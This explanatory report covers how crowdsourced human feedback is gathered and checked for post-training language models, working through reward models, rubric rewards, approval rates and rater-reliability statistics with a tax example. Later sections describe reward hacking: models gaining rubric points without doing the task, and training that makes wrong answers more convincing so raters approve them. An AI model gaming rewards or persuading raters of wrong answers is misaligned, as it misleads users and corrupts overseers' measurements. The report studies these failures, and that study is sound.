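# Crowdsourced Human Feedback for Training Frontier AI Models: Quality Control, Domain Coverage and Approval Rates

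## How contributors' work becomes training data

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of existing text. After this stage it can continue a document but is a poor assistant, so developers add a second stage, called post-training, in which it learns to answer questions and carry out tasks. Post-training needs questions with worked answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and written standards for marking answers, all of which are scarce on the open internet. Models now generate much of this material. Developers pay people, often thousands at a time, to supply the rest, which is loosely called "crowdsourced human feedback".

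### Who takes part

The developer trains the model on data it usually buys from a data company, such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, which recruits contributors and runs the software they work in. Contributors write or judge the data, and may be generalists or specialists such as practising lawyers. Reviewers, who check the contributors' work, include experienced contributors and AI agents. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents checking each item against the project's rules while human experts handle the edge cases. Developers can also manage this work themselves, without a data company. One founder described "substantially more in-housing" to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI.

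A contributor using the pseudonym Katya described her work on a Mercor project to The Verge, whose report 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). She and several hundred others wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each item took hours to write before going to reviewers. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

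### The kinds of data

An invented question, like one a tax accountant might write for such a project, helps distinguish the products. A married couple who file a joint US return voluntarily sell their home at a gain of $400,000. One spouse has owned and lived in the house for six years. The other moved in fourteen months before the sale. Neither has sold another home recently. How much of the gain is taxable?

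The US Internal Revenue Service's *Topic no. 701, Sale of your home* allows joint filers to exclude up to $500,000 of gain if each spouse has lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. The newcomer hasn't, so the couple can exclude only the $250,000 for which the long-standing owner qualifies alone, and the remaining $150,000 is taxable. The residence requirement is easy to overlook, which would lead to the wrong answer that the couple owe nothing.

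If the accountant writes out that answer in full, in the tone the developer wants, the result is a demonstration, which the model learns to imitate word by word. In a comparison, the accountant reads two answers that a model has written to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better". Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and that this is why the method works so well. He also cautions that the chosen answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

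Written reasoning gives the result and the steps that lead to it, here the ownership test, the use test, the limit and the subtraction. In a step-by-step correction, the accountant goes through the model's working and marks the first incorrect line. Both show where an answer goes wrong, which a preference alone cannot do. Neither is cheap to collect. In *Lecture 8*, a talk from his course on post-training, Lambert notes that developers seldom make extensive use of such fine-grained feedback.

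A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points, for marking any answer to this one question. Because the question has a single correct figure, the accountant can also supply a task with an automatic check, a short program that searches the model's final answer for 150,000. Automatic checks work best for software, since a test can run the model's code and show whether it works.

### From the brief to delivery

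The item starts with a contract and a set of instructions. The developer and the data company agree on what they want, how to handle awkward cases, and which aim takes priority when two conflict. For the tax project, the instructions might be to write realistic questions that have one defensible answer and that the current model usually gets wrong.

The accountant drafts the question, tries it on the model, and keeps it if the model gets it wrong. She writes the worked solution and then the rubric. A second accountant may solve the question without seeing the solution. According to Barber and Denain, this check matters most for tasks that the model never solves, since a failure rate of 100% can mean that the question is hard or that it is impossible. A reviewer then compares the solution with the rubric and returns the item if they disagree. Otherwise, the data company delivers it in a batch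 to the developer, who inspects the batch and accepts it or sends items back.

Lambert, who has bought such data, describes a contract of roughly $500,000 under which comparisons arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard much of the early batches while both sides work out what they meant. Comparisons lose value faster than demonstrations do, because they help most when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a closely related one. A developer therefore cannot simply stockpile comparisons.

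### From comparisons to a reward

During training a model writes far more answers than any workforce could read. Developers bridge the gap with a reward model, a second model that learns from a limited number of comparisons to score any answer with a single number. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

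P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

Suppose the correct tax answer, A, scores 2.0 and the tempting one, B, scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and exp(-1.5) is about 0.22, so the predicted chance that a contributor prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.22), or 82%. Equal scores would give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning without another score to compare it with, and it does not show that an answer is correct.

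Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices contributors made. Lambert's *Lecture 2* derives the penalty for each comparison as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the contributor chose A and 1.70 if the contributor chose B, in which case the adjustment pulls the two scores towards each other. The formula does not check answers against tax law, so if most contributors are misled by the pleasant answer, the reward model will learn to score it higher.

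The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its original behavior.

### When a rubric or a check supplies the reward

A rubric removes the need to learn a score from comparisons. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical calculation. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether each criterion holds. Desirable properties carry positive points and undesirable ones carry negative points. The reward is the sum of the absolute values of the points for desirable properties that are present and undesirable properties that are absent, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the points, so it falls between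 0 and 1.

The accountant's rubric might give 5 points for stating a taxable gain of $150,000, 3 for explaining that the second spouse fails the use test, 2 for saying that the couple must report the sale, and minus 4 for claiming that they can exclude the whole gain. An answer that avoids this error is credited with 4 points, so the maximum is 14. An answer that gives the right figure and the explanation but doesn't mention reporting earns (5+3+4)/14, or 0.86. "You owe nothing" earns 0. An answer that only advises the couple to see an accountant earns 4/14, or 0.29, because it avoids the error. The accountant may not have noticed that the weights give an evasive answer this much credit.

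The automatic check is cruder. It gives 1 to any answer with the right figure, even one that reached $150,000 by bad reasoning, and 0 to all others. Developers can combine automatic checks with rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code to check criteria with a definite target, such as a time or an option letter, and a language model to judge criteria that require an understanding of the text. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also treats rubrics as a complement to automatic checks, useful even in mathematics, where they can penalise spurious steps in an answer that has the correct result.

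A reward model blends the choices of many contributors, whereas a rubric applies the judgement of one expert or a small group, including anything they overlooked, to every answer the model tries. These omissions can at least be found, because a low reward can be traced to a named criterion that someone can read and correct. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes the sensible precaution of using a rubric in training only once it ranks known good and mediocre outputs in the order the experts prefer. Even so, models find ways to collect points without doing the task, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to this as the most important mark of quality.

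### Three approval rates

People in this trade use "approval rate" and "acceptance rate" for quantities that have little to do with one another.

| Rate | What it counts | Who computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor approval rate | Past submissions approved, as a share of those approved or rejected | The platform, from its customers' decisions or its own reviewers' |
| Acceptance rate | Delivered items that the developer accepts, often at first review, as a share of items delivered | The developer or the data company |
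| Output approval rate | A model's answers that people approve or prefer, as a share of answers judged | The developer, or a public ranking site |

The contributor approval rate comes from older crowdsourcing platforms. Amazon Mechanical Turk's documentation page *GetRequesterWorkerStatistic* gives the calculation shown in the table. In an example from CloudResearch's *Participant Approval Ratings*, someone with five rejections in 500 projects has a 99% rating. Customers can use the rate to filter whom they hire. Rates run high partly because approval is the default. Prolific, which supplies participants for research studies, approves any submission nobody has reviewed within 21 days, according to its *Submissions guide*. It also advises researchers to consider approving honest but poor-quality work and leaving it out of their analysis. The approval rate therefore measures how rarely customers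 refused to pay, and only loosely reflects the quality of the work.

Scale AI offers the best-known acceptance rate: the developers it works with, Scale AI reports, accept 97% of its data on the first pass. The seller publishes this number without describing how the buyers inspect, so an outsider cannot tell a demanding customer's 97% from a hurried one's. (Mercor's "acceptance rate" of 1% to 2%, which the news site Bianet cites, is something else again: the share of applicants it takes on.)

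Output approval rates come from thumbs-up buttons, side-by-side comparisons inside products, and paid raters. Of the three kinds of approval rate, only this one describes the model.

The tax item shows how much the approval rates can differ. Suppose the data company has approved 198 of the accountant's 200 past submissions, a contributor approval rate of 99%, and approves this one too. The developer accepts only 45 of the 50 items in the batch at first review, or 90%. It returns hers because she did not say why the couple sold, and a move forced by work or illness could entitle the newcomer to part of the exclusion. She adds "by choice" and the developer accepts the item. After training, the model correctly answers that $150,000 is taxable, and 60 of the 100 users who see the answer approve. When the older model told them they owed nothing, 75 approved, so in this invented case the output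 approval rate fell because the model improved.

### From generalists to specialists

As models stopped making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones became harder for generalists to spot. A generalist can judge which of two replies is more polite, but may not be able to tell which of two fluent, plausible tax answers is right. Developers also need people to write fewer of the demonstrations. According to Lambert, about 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a leading model soon after ChatGPT appeared. He says strong models now write most demonstrations, and developers need people mainly for unfamiliar tasks, such as those in health care and law.

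According to 凤凰网's article, developers also had a commercial motive. Chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but weren't reliable enough for real work, and the industry worried that progress would plateau. Programming was the exception, because developers could check whether code ran. They set out to build comparable tests for finance, advertising and other fields, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work consists of.

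Computing costs push the same way. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task with its grader typically costs $200 to $2,000, while the data company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing to train on each one. Saving money on a task can therefore waste the larger amount spent on computing. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize concludes that developers will turn from masses of low-paid contractors to full-time experts. Mechanize has a financial interest in this conclusion because it sells expensive tasks, but the market has moved in roughly this direction. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace open since 2005, shut permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). The Decoder notes in *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* that AI developers now tend to use vendors with vetted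 experts. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

Some projects still use generalists. After the client cancelled Katya's first project, she rated chatbot conversations with people who seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She judged whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone, which requires care but no professional licence.

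### Why so little of it is public

As of 2026, Lambert knows of no openly released model that comes with all its human preference data and the methods behind it. In *The future of open human feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) likewise write that the leading developers collect most feedback and keep it to themselves. Disclosure in general has worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores what developers reveal each year, gives an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data among the most opaque areas.

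AI developers have reason to keep their data orders secret, because a competitor who saw a brief for 5,000 tax questions would learn what the next model is meant to do and where the present one is weak. Exclusive rights to a set of tasks cost four to five times the ordinary price, according to two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain, and publishing the tasks would waste that money. Data companies' standard contracts also often forbid publication. When hackers broke into Mercor's systems in spring 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) listed training methods among the secrets that may have leaked.

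The instructions given to contributors are perhaps the most important information that outsiders lack. OpenAI published a set in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but later deleted it; Lambert recovered a copy. Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but without the instructions and the resulting judgements, outsiders cannot check whether contributors rewarded that behaviour.

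## The statistics of checking contributors

Developers buy human judgements because they don't have the answers themselves, so they can't check most of the judgements against an answer key. They can still learn a good deal from the few items with known answers, patterns of agreement among contributors, and contributors' records with earlier customers.

### Gold items

Suppose a data company mixes ten gold items, tasks with known answers, into a new contributor's first batch and keeps anyone who gets at least nine right. The chance that a contributor who is right 70% of the time will pass is

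10 × 0.7^9 × 0.3 + 0.7^10 = 0.149

or about 15%. The same calculation gives 74% for a contributor who is right 90% of the time, so the test turns away 26% of these good contributors. If applicants divide evenly between the two types, about one in six of those who pass is the weaker type.

Lowering the pass mark to eight cuts failures among the good contributors to 7%, but lets 38% of the weak ones pass. Reducing both errors at once takes more gold items. With fifty items and a pass mark of 41, about 4% of the weak contributors pass and 2.5% of the good ones fail. Gold items are expensive, though, because each needs a trustworthy answer and the company pays every contributor who answers it without getting any new data. Reusing the same items spreads the cost, but contributors learn to recognise them.

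A gold item also has to look like ordinary work. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, put sums such as 17 − 12 among the statements of a questionnaire about mobile phones. Nearly everyone got the sums right, but only about 40% of ordinary participants also responded sensibly to two statements with obvious answers, such as that a runner who finishes a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired. The sums stood out, so people who were skimming still noticed them.

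The answer key must also be correct. If whoever wrote it overlooked the residence requirement in the home-sale question, the test would reject the accountants who know the law.

In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) recommend that contributors pass a set of gold items before they start and that managers monitor agreement during the work. They say the common practice is to hand out written instructions and check quality after the data are collected.

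### Majority votes

Another approach is to give the same item to several people. If three contributors are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8^3 + 3 × 0.8^2 × 0.2 = 0.896

If five contributors each answer a two-choice question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. The gain depends on their accuracy. With three contributors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 65% of the time, and if each is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single contributor. Eckman and colleagues put the usual number in large labelling projects at about three contributors per item.

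All of this assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that every contributor gets the same one item in ten wrong, and that each is independently right on eight-ninths of the rest. Each is still 80% accurate overall, but a majority of three now reaches only 87%, and adding more voters can't raise accuracy above 90%. If contributors share all their errors, a majority of three is no more accurate than one contributor and costs the developer three times as much.

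Contributors can come to share errors in many ways. An ambiguous sentence in the instructions misleads everyone who reads it. A machine's suggestion may do the same. Eckman and colleagues warn about pre-labelling, in which contributors see a proposed label and only confirm or correct it. This is faster and cheaper than labelling from scratch, but people tend to go along with the suggestion, and they all see the same one.

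### Agreement corrected for chance

Data companies often report agreement between contributors, partly because measuring it doesn't require an answer key. The raw percentage can make contributors look more reliable than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two contributors each judge the same 100 answers as sound or flawed. They agree that 85 are sound and 5 are flawed, and disagree on the other 10, with each calling 5 of those flawed. They agree 90% of the time, but each calls 90% of the answers sound, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree, on average, on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers.

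Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the contributors achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

With raw agreement of 90% and chance agreement of 82%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the two raters had instead agreed on 45 sound and 45 flawed answers out of 100, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. A kappa therefore means little unless the reader also knows how common each label is.

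Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement/expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from everybody's pooled labels would differ. In the first example, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it handles any number of contributors, including those who skipped some items, and can count a large disagreement more heavily than a small one. This weighting suits comparisons on a scale, where "much better" against "slightly better" is a milder conflict than a disagreement about which answer is better.

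Both coefficients measure agreement, not accuracy. Two accountants who have both forgotten the residence requirement might judge 100 answers about home sales. They correctly approve 30 and correctly reject 30, but they wrongly approve the other 40, in which the model has made the same mistake they make. Because they agree on every answer, both coefficients equal 1, even though 40% of their labels are wrong. Adding a third accountant who knows the rule would lower the agreement.

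### Estimating each contributor's errors

A majority vote gives the best and worst contributors equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weight contributors without an answer key. They were studying errors in patient records, where nobody knew the patient's true state. Their method is still in use, and Toloka, a data company, includes it in its software.

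The method describes each contributor by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each label for each true class. Take an invented case in which Ana, Ben and Caro judge ten answers:

| Answers | Ana | Ben | Caro | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | sound | sound | sound | sound |
| 5 to 7 | flawed | flawed | sound | flawed |
| 8 and 9 | flawed | sound | flawed | flawed |
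| 10 | flawed | sound | sound | sound |

We first treat the majority label as the truth, which makes five answers sound and five flawed, and then count each person's errors. Ben and Caro recognise every sound answer, but Ben calls two of the five flawed answers sound, and Caro calls three sound. Ana catches all five flawed answers but calls one of the five sound answers, number 10, flawed.

Next, turn the calculation round and use these error rates to reconsider the truth. If π(k) is the share of answers in class k, and each θ is the probability that a contributor gives the label she actually gave when the true class is k, then

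P(true class is k) is proportional to π(k) × θ(Ana) × θ(Ben) × θ(Caro)

For answer 10, "sound" gets 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.10 and "flawed" gets 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. The probability that the answer is flawed is therefore 0.12/0.22, or 55%, although two of the three people called it sound. Ben and Caro each miss flawed answers so often that they should sometimes miss the same one.

Both steps are then repeated. Answer 10 counts as 55% flawed in the new error rates, which are used to recalculate its probability of being flawed. That probability rises to 78%, 89% and 95%, and eventually approaches 100%. By then Ana has a perfect record, Ben catches half of the flawed answers and Caro catches a third. The other nine answers keep their original labels throughout. Statisticians call this alternation expectation–maximisation, or EM.

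Thirty labels are too few to justify complete certainty. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are seldom believable. Their software adds a mild prior assumption that contributors are right 60% of the time, with about the weight of eight observations. Collecting more labels per person also helps.

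### Where the model fails

The model rests on strong assumptions, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out. It assumes that contributors behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent once the true class is fixed. It also assumes that a contributor's chance of error depends only on the class, so a subtle flaw is as easy to catch as a glaring one. In practice, contributors get tired, and flaws vary in how hard they are to catch.

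The most important assumption is that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose all three people agree on seven answers, four sound and three flawed, and Ana alone calls the other three flawed. Ana is right about those three, and Ben and Caro are wrong because they learned the tax rules from the same faulty summary. The method starts from the majority, so it concludes that Ben and Caro never err and that Ana wrongly calls three of the seven sound answers flawed. However many times the method repeats its steps, it still counts Ben and Caro's shared mistake against Ana. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence the key assumption and describes the model as a simplified but very useful version of reality. It adds that the quality of an EM solution is hard to guarantee in general.

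The number of unknowns is also a problem. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that it grows with the number of contributors and with the square of the number of classes. On a five-point scale, each contributor's confusion matrix has 20 free probabilities, so 1,000 contributors have 20,000. Thirty labels from one person are too few to estimate 20 probabilities reliably. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) found that the model overfits, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the sample, and proposed simpler variants. Pullin and colleagues describe a compromise that draws each person's estimates towards those of the whole group, so the model treats a newcomer as average until there is enough evidence to the contrary.

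Gold items can anchor the estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that classified code comments, starting from 400 human labels. Some such anchor is necessary with only two judges. For a sound-or-flawed label, two judges produce four possible pairs of labels and hence three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns, so many combinations of error rates would fit equally well.

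All these methods need several judgements of the same item, which a developer cannot get when users compare answers to their own questions. Nor can it plant gold items there. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to draw the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and to see how often each user picks the stronger one. If the stronger model deserves to win a share μ of the comparisons, and η is the user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

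P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

A user who picks the stronger model's response 60% of the time may be fully attentive, if attentive users prefer that response 60% of the time (μ = 0.6), or barely attentive (η = 0.2), if they always prefer it (μ = 1). Choices alone cannot distinguish these cases, so Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. Even when μ is known to be 0.6, an attentive user picks the stronger model only ten percentage points more often than someone choosing at random, a difference of two standard errors after 100 choices. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's style will also look inattentive.

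### Paying for careful work

A buyer can also try to set pay so that careful work is worth the contributor's time. Suppose care takes an extra 30 cents' worth of her time per item and raises her accuracy from 60% to 90%. If one item in ten is gold and she earns a bonus for each correct gold answer, care raises her expected earnings per item by 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, of the bonus. The bonus must therefore exceed $10 to make care worthwhile. With half as many gold items, it would have to exceed $20.

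Scored gold items can also encourage contributors to report their confidence honestly, which helps the company decide which labels to recheck. Under a quadratic scoring rule, a contributor who reports a probability p that her label is right earns 1 − (1 − p)^2 points if it is right and 1 − p^2 if it is wrong. If she is 70% sure, she can expect 0.79 points for reporting 70%, 0.75 for reporting 50%, and 0.70 for reporting 100%. Her expected score is highest when she reports what she believes, though that belief may still be wrong.

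Where there is no key at all, a buyer can score contributors against one another, an approach that economists call peer prediction. Simply paying people when they agree is a poor version of it, since they can collect the full amount by calling everything sound. A better version subtracts the agreement they would show on unrelated items:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

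Two people who always say "sound" now score 1 − 1 = 0. If half the answers are flawed, two careful people who are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, agree on 68% of shared items and 50% of different ones, for a score of 0.18. Careful work therefore scores higher, but only if the other person is careful too. A careful contributor paired with somebody who tosses a coin also scores 0, so contributors who expect everyone else to slack have no incentive to be careful.

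Shared shortcuts are more worrying. Suppose both people skip the reading and call the longer half of the answers sound. They agree on every shared item and on half of the different ones, for a score of 0.5, nearly three times the score for honest work. Peer prediction rewards any signal that contributors share, and they can share a preference for long answers much more easily than a sound grasp of tax law. A few gold items that include long but flawed answers would expose the shortcut, so the scheme reduces the need for an answer key but doesn't remove it.

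### The contributor approval rate as a screen

The contributor approval rate costs a buyer nothing, because earlier customers have already done the checking. How much it reveals depends on how well they did it. If customers approve all good work and catch only some of the bad,

approval rate = 1 − (share of work that is bad × share of bad work caught)

When reviewers catch 10% of bad work, a contributor whose work is 30% bad has an approval rate of 97%, and one whose work is 5% bad has a rate of 99.5%. A difference of 25 percentage points in quality becomes a difference of 2.5 points in approval rate. The usual 95% requirement would admit someone half of whose work is bad, and a contributor whose work was all bad would still have a 90% approval rate.

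Customers seem to catch few poor submissions. Researchers rejected 0.5% of 40 million submissions by survey participants recruited through CloudResearch. If 10% of those submissions were poor, in line with usual estimates for surveys, researchers caught at most one poor submission in twenty.

Even so, the approval rate was once a useful screen. *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) revisited a recommendation that Peer had helped establish in 2014, which was to filter by approval rate and leave out attention checks. The 2014 experiment recruited 694 people on Mechanical Turk and compared those above 95% approval with those below. Only 2.6% of the high-rated group failed at least one attention check, against 34% of the low-rated group. In the low-rated group, 16% said yes when asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart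 attack while watching television. Adding attention checks made no measurable difference to the quality of data from the high-rated group. There was already a hint of trouble, though, because in a follow-up the researchers could find only 30 people below 90% approval in ten days.

The 2021 tests were much less encouraging. In the second, all participants had at least 95% approval and 100 earlier submissions. On a seven-point index of attention, comprehension and honesty, participants recruited directly from Mechanical Turk averaged 4.6. Those recruited through CloudResearch, which draws on the same pool but was set to block people it had identified as unreliable, averaged 5.8, and Prolific's participants averaged 5.9. Three of the five authors work for Prolific, which is a reason for caution about the ranking of platforms. It is little reason to doubt that the approval filter is weak, because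 Prolific uses that filter too. The abstract reports that approval ratings did not predict quality, but the second test showed a small positive relationship, as one would expect if the ratings still carried some information but were confined to a narrow range near the maximum.

Shimoni and Axelrod tested the approval filter itself in 2024. They recruited one group with no requirements, one with at least 95% approval, and one of "Masters", whom Amazon selected by monitoring their performance. In each of the first two groups, fewer than 20% passed all five attention checks, compared with at least 90% of Masters. The last check was strict, accepting only the strongest possible disagreement with the statement that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad, but a second measure showed the same pattern. People answered two wordings of each question, and the correlation between their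 two sets of answers was about 0.7 for Masters and no more than about 0.2 in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Shimoni and Axelrod repeated the experiment with another questionnaire and got similar results.

The Masters reported an average approval rate of 99.67%. By the formula above, if 10% of bad work is caught, about 3.3% of their work would be bad. A threshold near 99.6% might therefore do better than 95%, but the experiment didn't test one, and reliably telling 99.6% from 97% takes a long record. Over 100 submissions, a contributor with a true approval rate of 97% will show 99% or better about a fifth of the time.

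Further supporting evidence appears on the website of Prolific, a competitor of Mechanical Turk. An abstract there, *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, describes a test with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". In over 96% of pairs, Mechanical Turk participants who agreed with one statement were more likely to agree with its opposite, and recruiting only people with high reputations did not solve the problem.

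Inflated ratings may not fully explain the decline since 2014, because the workers also changed. PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026) reports the view of Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organiser, that many had left for competing platforms before the closure. These experiments also tested survey participants, whose tasks are much simpler than writing a worked tax solution. The ceiling will still appear wherever customers seldom reject work, and expert work is harder to check than a survey.

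### When there is no single right answer

Gold items and the Dawid-Skene model both assume that each question has a true label, so that every answer is either right or wrong. This holds for the home-sale question, but there may be no true label for whether a reply to a grieving user is warm enough. In that case, the statistician has to decide what counts as an error before estimating how many there are.

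Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, compare two definitions of a labeling error. The first is a departure from the consensus. The second allows each person her own reading and counts a label as an error if she later rejects it. They applied both definitions to 500 items in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained why. Two months later the same people reviewed the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

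Ambiguity multiplied the odds of departing from the consensus by about nine, raising the probability for a typical contributor from roughly 6% to 35%. Part of this increase is a product of the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous items. Under the second definition, the result was reversed, and people were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones. After two months, contributors often still agreed with their own readings that a majority vote would have discarded as mistakes.

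Chew and colleagues also offer a test of which definition fits a task, based on who accepts whose labels. If everyone has trouble with the same items but otherwise accepts one another's labels at similar rates, it is reasonable to assume a single truth. If particular pairs of people consistently accept each other's reasoning, they probably share a reading that others do not. Many tasks will show both patterns.

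Even when the result is clear, a developer has to decide what to do with it. Suppose 60% of contributors consistently prefer brief answers and 40% consistently prefer thorough ones. The Dawid-Skene model would assign high error rates to the second group, and a company that paid or dismissed people based on those rates would soon have data showing only the majority's preference. It could instead keep the split or deliberately train for one group, but it would need to know whom the model is for. Eckman and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a mostly straight group of contributors rates anti-gay posts as harmless. A survey researcher would first ask which population the contributors are supposed to represent, but labelling projects seldom specify one.

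## When a higher approval rate means a better model

For questions with one right answer, such as the home-sale question, a developer can ask people whether they approve of a model's answers from before and after training, then compare the two approval rates. If the rate goes up, the model may be right more often, or its wrong answers may have become more convincing.

### Splitting the approval rate

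People approve some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

A = c × t + (1 − c) × f

where A is the output approval rate, c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the approval rate for correct answers, and f is the false approval rate.

Suppose a model gets half of a set of tax questions right, and raters approve 85% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then

A = 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.625

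or 62.5%. After training, the model still gets half of the questions right, but it writes more confidently and quotes the tax code. Raters now approve 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so A is 0.45 + 0.30, or 75%. Approval has risen by 12.5 points, ten of them from wrong answers, and accuracy hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but experimenters have measured rises in false approval with real raters.

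The approval rate can also understate progress. If t and f had stayed at 85% and 40%, ten more correct answers per hundred would have raised approval by only 4.5 points. Raters would have approved an average of 8.5 of those ten answers, but they were already approving four of the ten wrong answers being replaced.

### Working back to accuracy

Someone who knows t and f can rearrange the identity to recover the accuracy:

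c = (A − f)/(t − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper about estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. The correction requires raters who approve correct answers more often than wrong ones. For the untrained model, it gives (0.625 − 0.40)/(0.85 − 0.40), or 50%, which is the correct value.

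The danger lies in reusing the old error rates. A developer who measured t and f before training and applied them to the new approval rate would get

c = (0.75 − 0.40)/(0.85 − 0.40) = 0.78

The true rate is still 50%. The apparent gain was 12.5 points in the raw approval rate and 28 points after the correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. Two language-model raters marked biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw marks put it about 12 points behind. Correcting the marks for both models with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points with one rater and 22 with the other. Both raters were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's, so no single set of error rates fit both models. Comparing a model before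 and after training poses the same problem, especially if the training aimed at raters' approval.

The developer therefore has to measure t and f again, by getting reference labels for a random sample of the new model's answers. With the new rates, the corrected estimate is (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60), or 50%. This estimate is more sensitive to errors in t and f, because the formula divides by t − f, which has shrunk from 0.45 to 0.30. If the sample put f at 55% instead of 60%, the estimate would be 57%. When Fiedler gave each model its own error rates in the biology test, the 95% interval for the difference between the models ran from −64 to +53 points with one rater.

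A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the accuracy that experts find in the sample and uses the approvals only to adjust it:

estimated c = accuracy in the sample + λ × (approval of all answers − approval of the sample)

The best λ for the trained tax model is about 0.4. Suppose experts find 52% of the sample correct, and raters approved 77% of the sample but 75% of all answers. The sample was then slightly favorable, so we subtract 0.4 times the 2-point difference, which lowers the estimate to 51.2%. In Fiedler's biology test, this method identified the right leader, though it put the lead at 13 to 15 points.

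By the same arithmetic, with t at 90% and f at 60%, even an unlimited number of approvals would reduce the number of expert labels required here for a given precision by only 12%, compared with 72% if t were 95% and f were 10%.

### Why training tends to raise false approval

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert quotes the better-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

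The identity shows how this happens to approval. When approval is the reward, an approved mistake is rewarded as much as an approved correct answer. At the starting values in the tax example, a ten-point rise in accuracy adds 4.5 points of approval, while a ten-point rise in f adds 5. Once t is 90% and f is 60%, ten points of accuracy add only 3, so the reward for being right shrinks as raters become easier to fool. The risk is greatest in hard subjects, where the model gives more wrong answers that raters could approve. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a ten-point rise in f would add only one point of approval.

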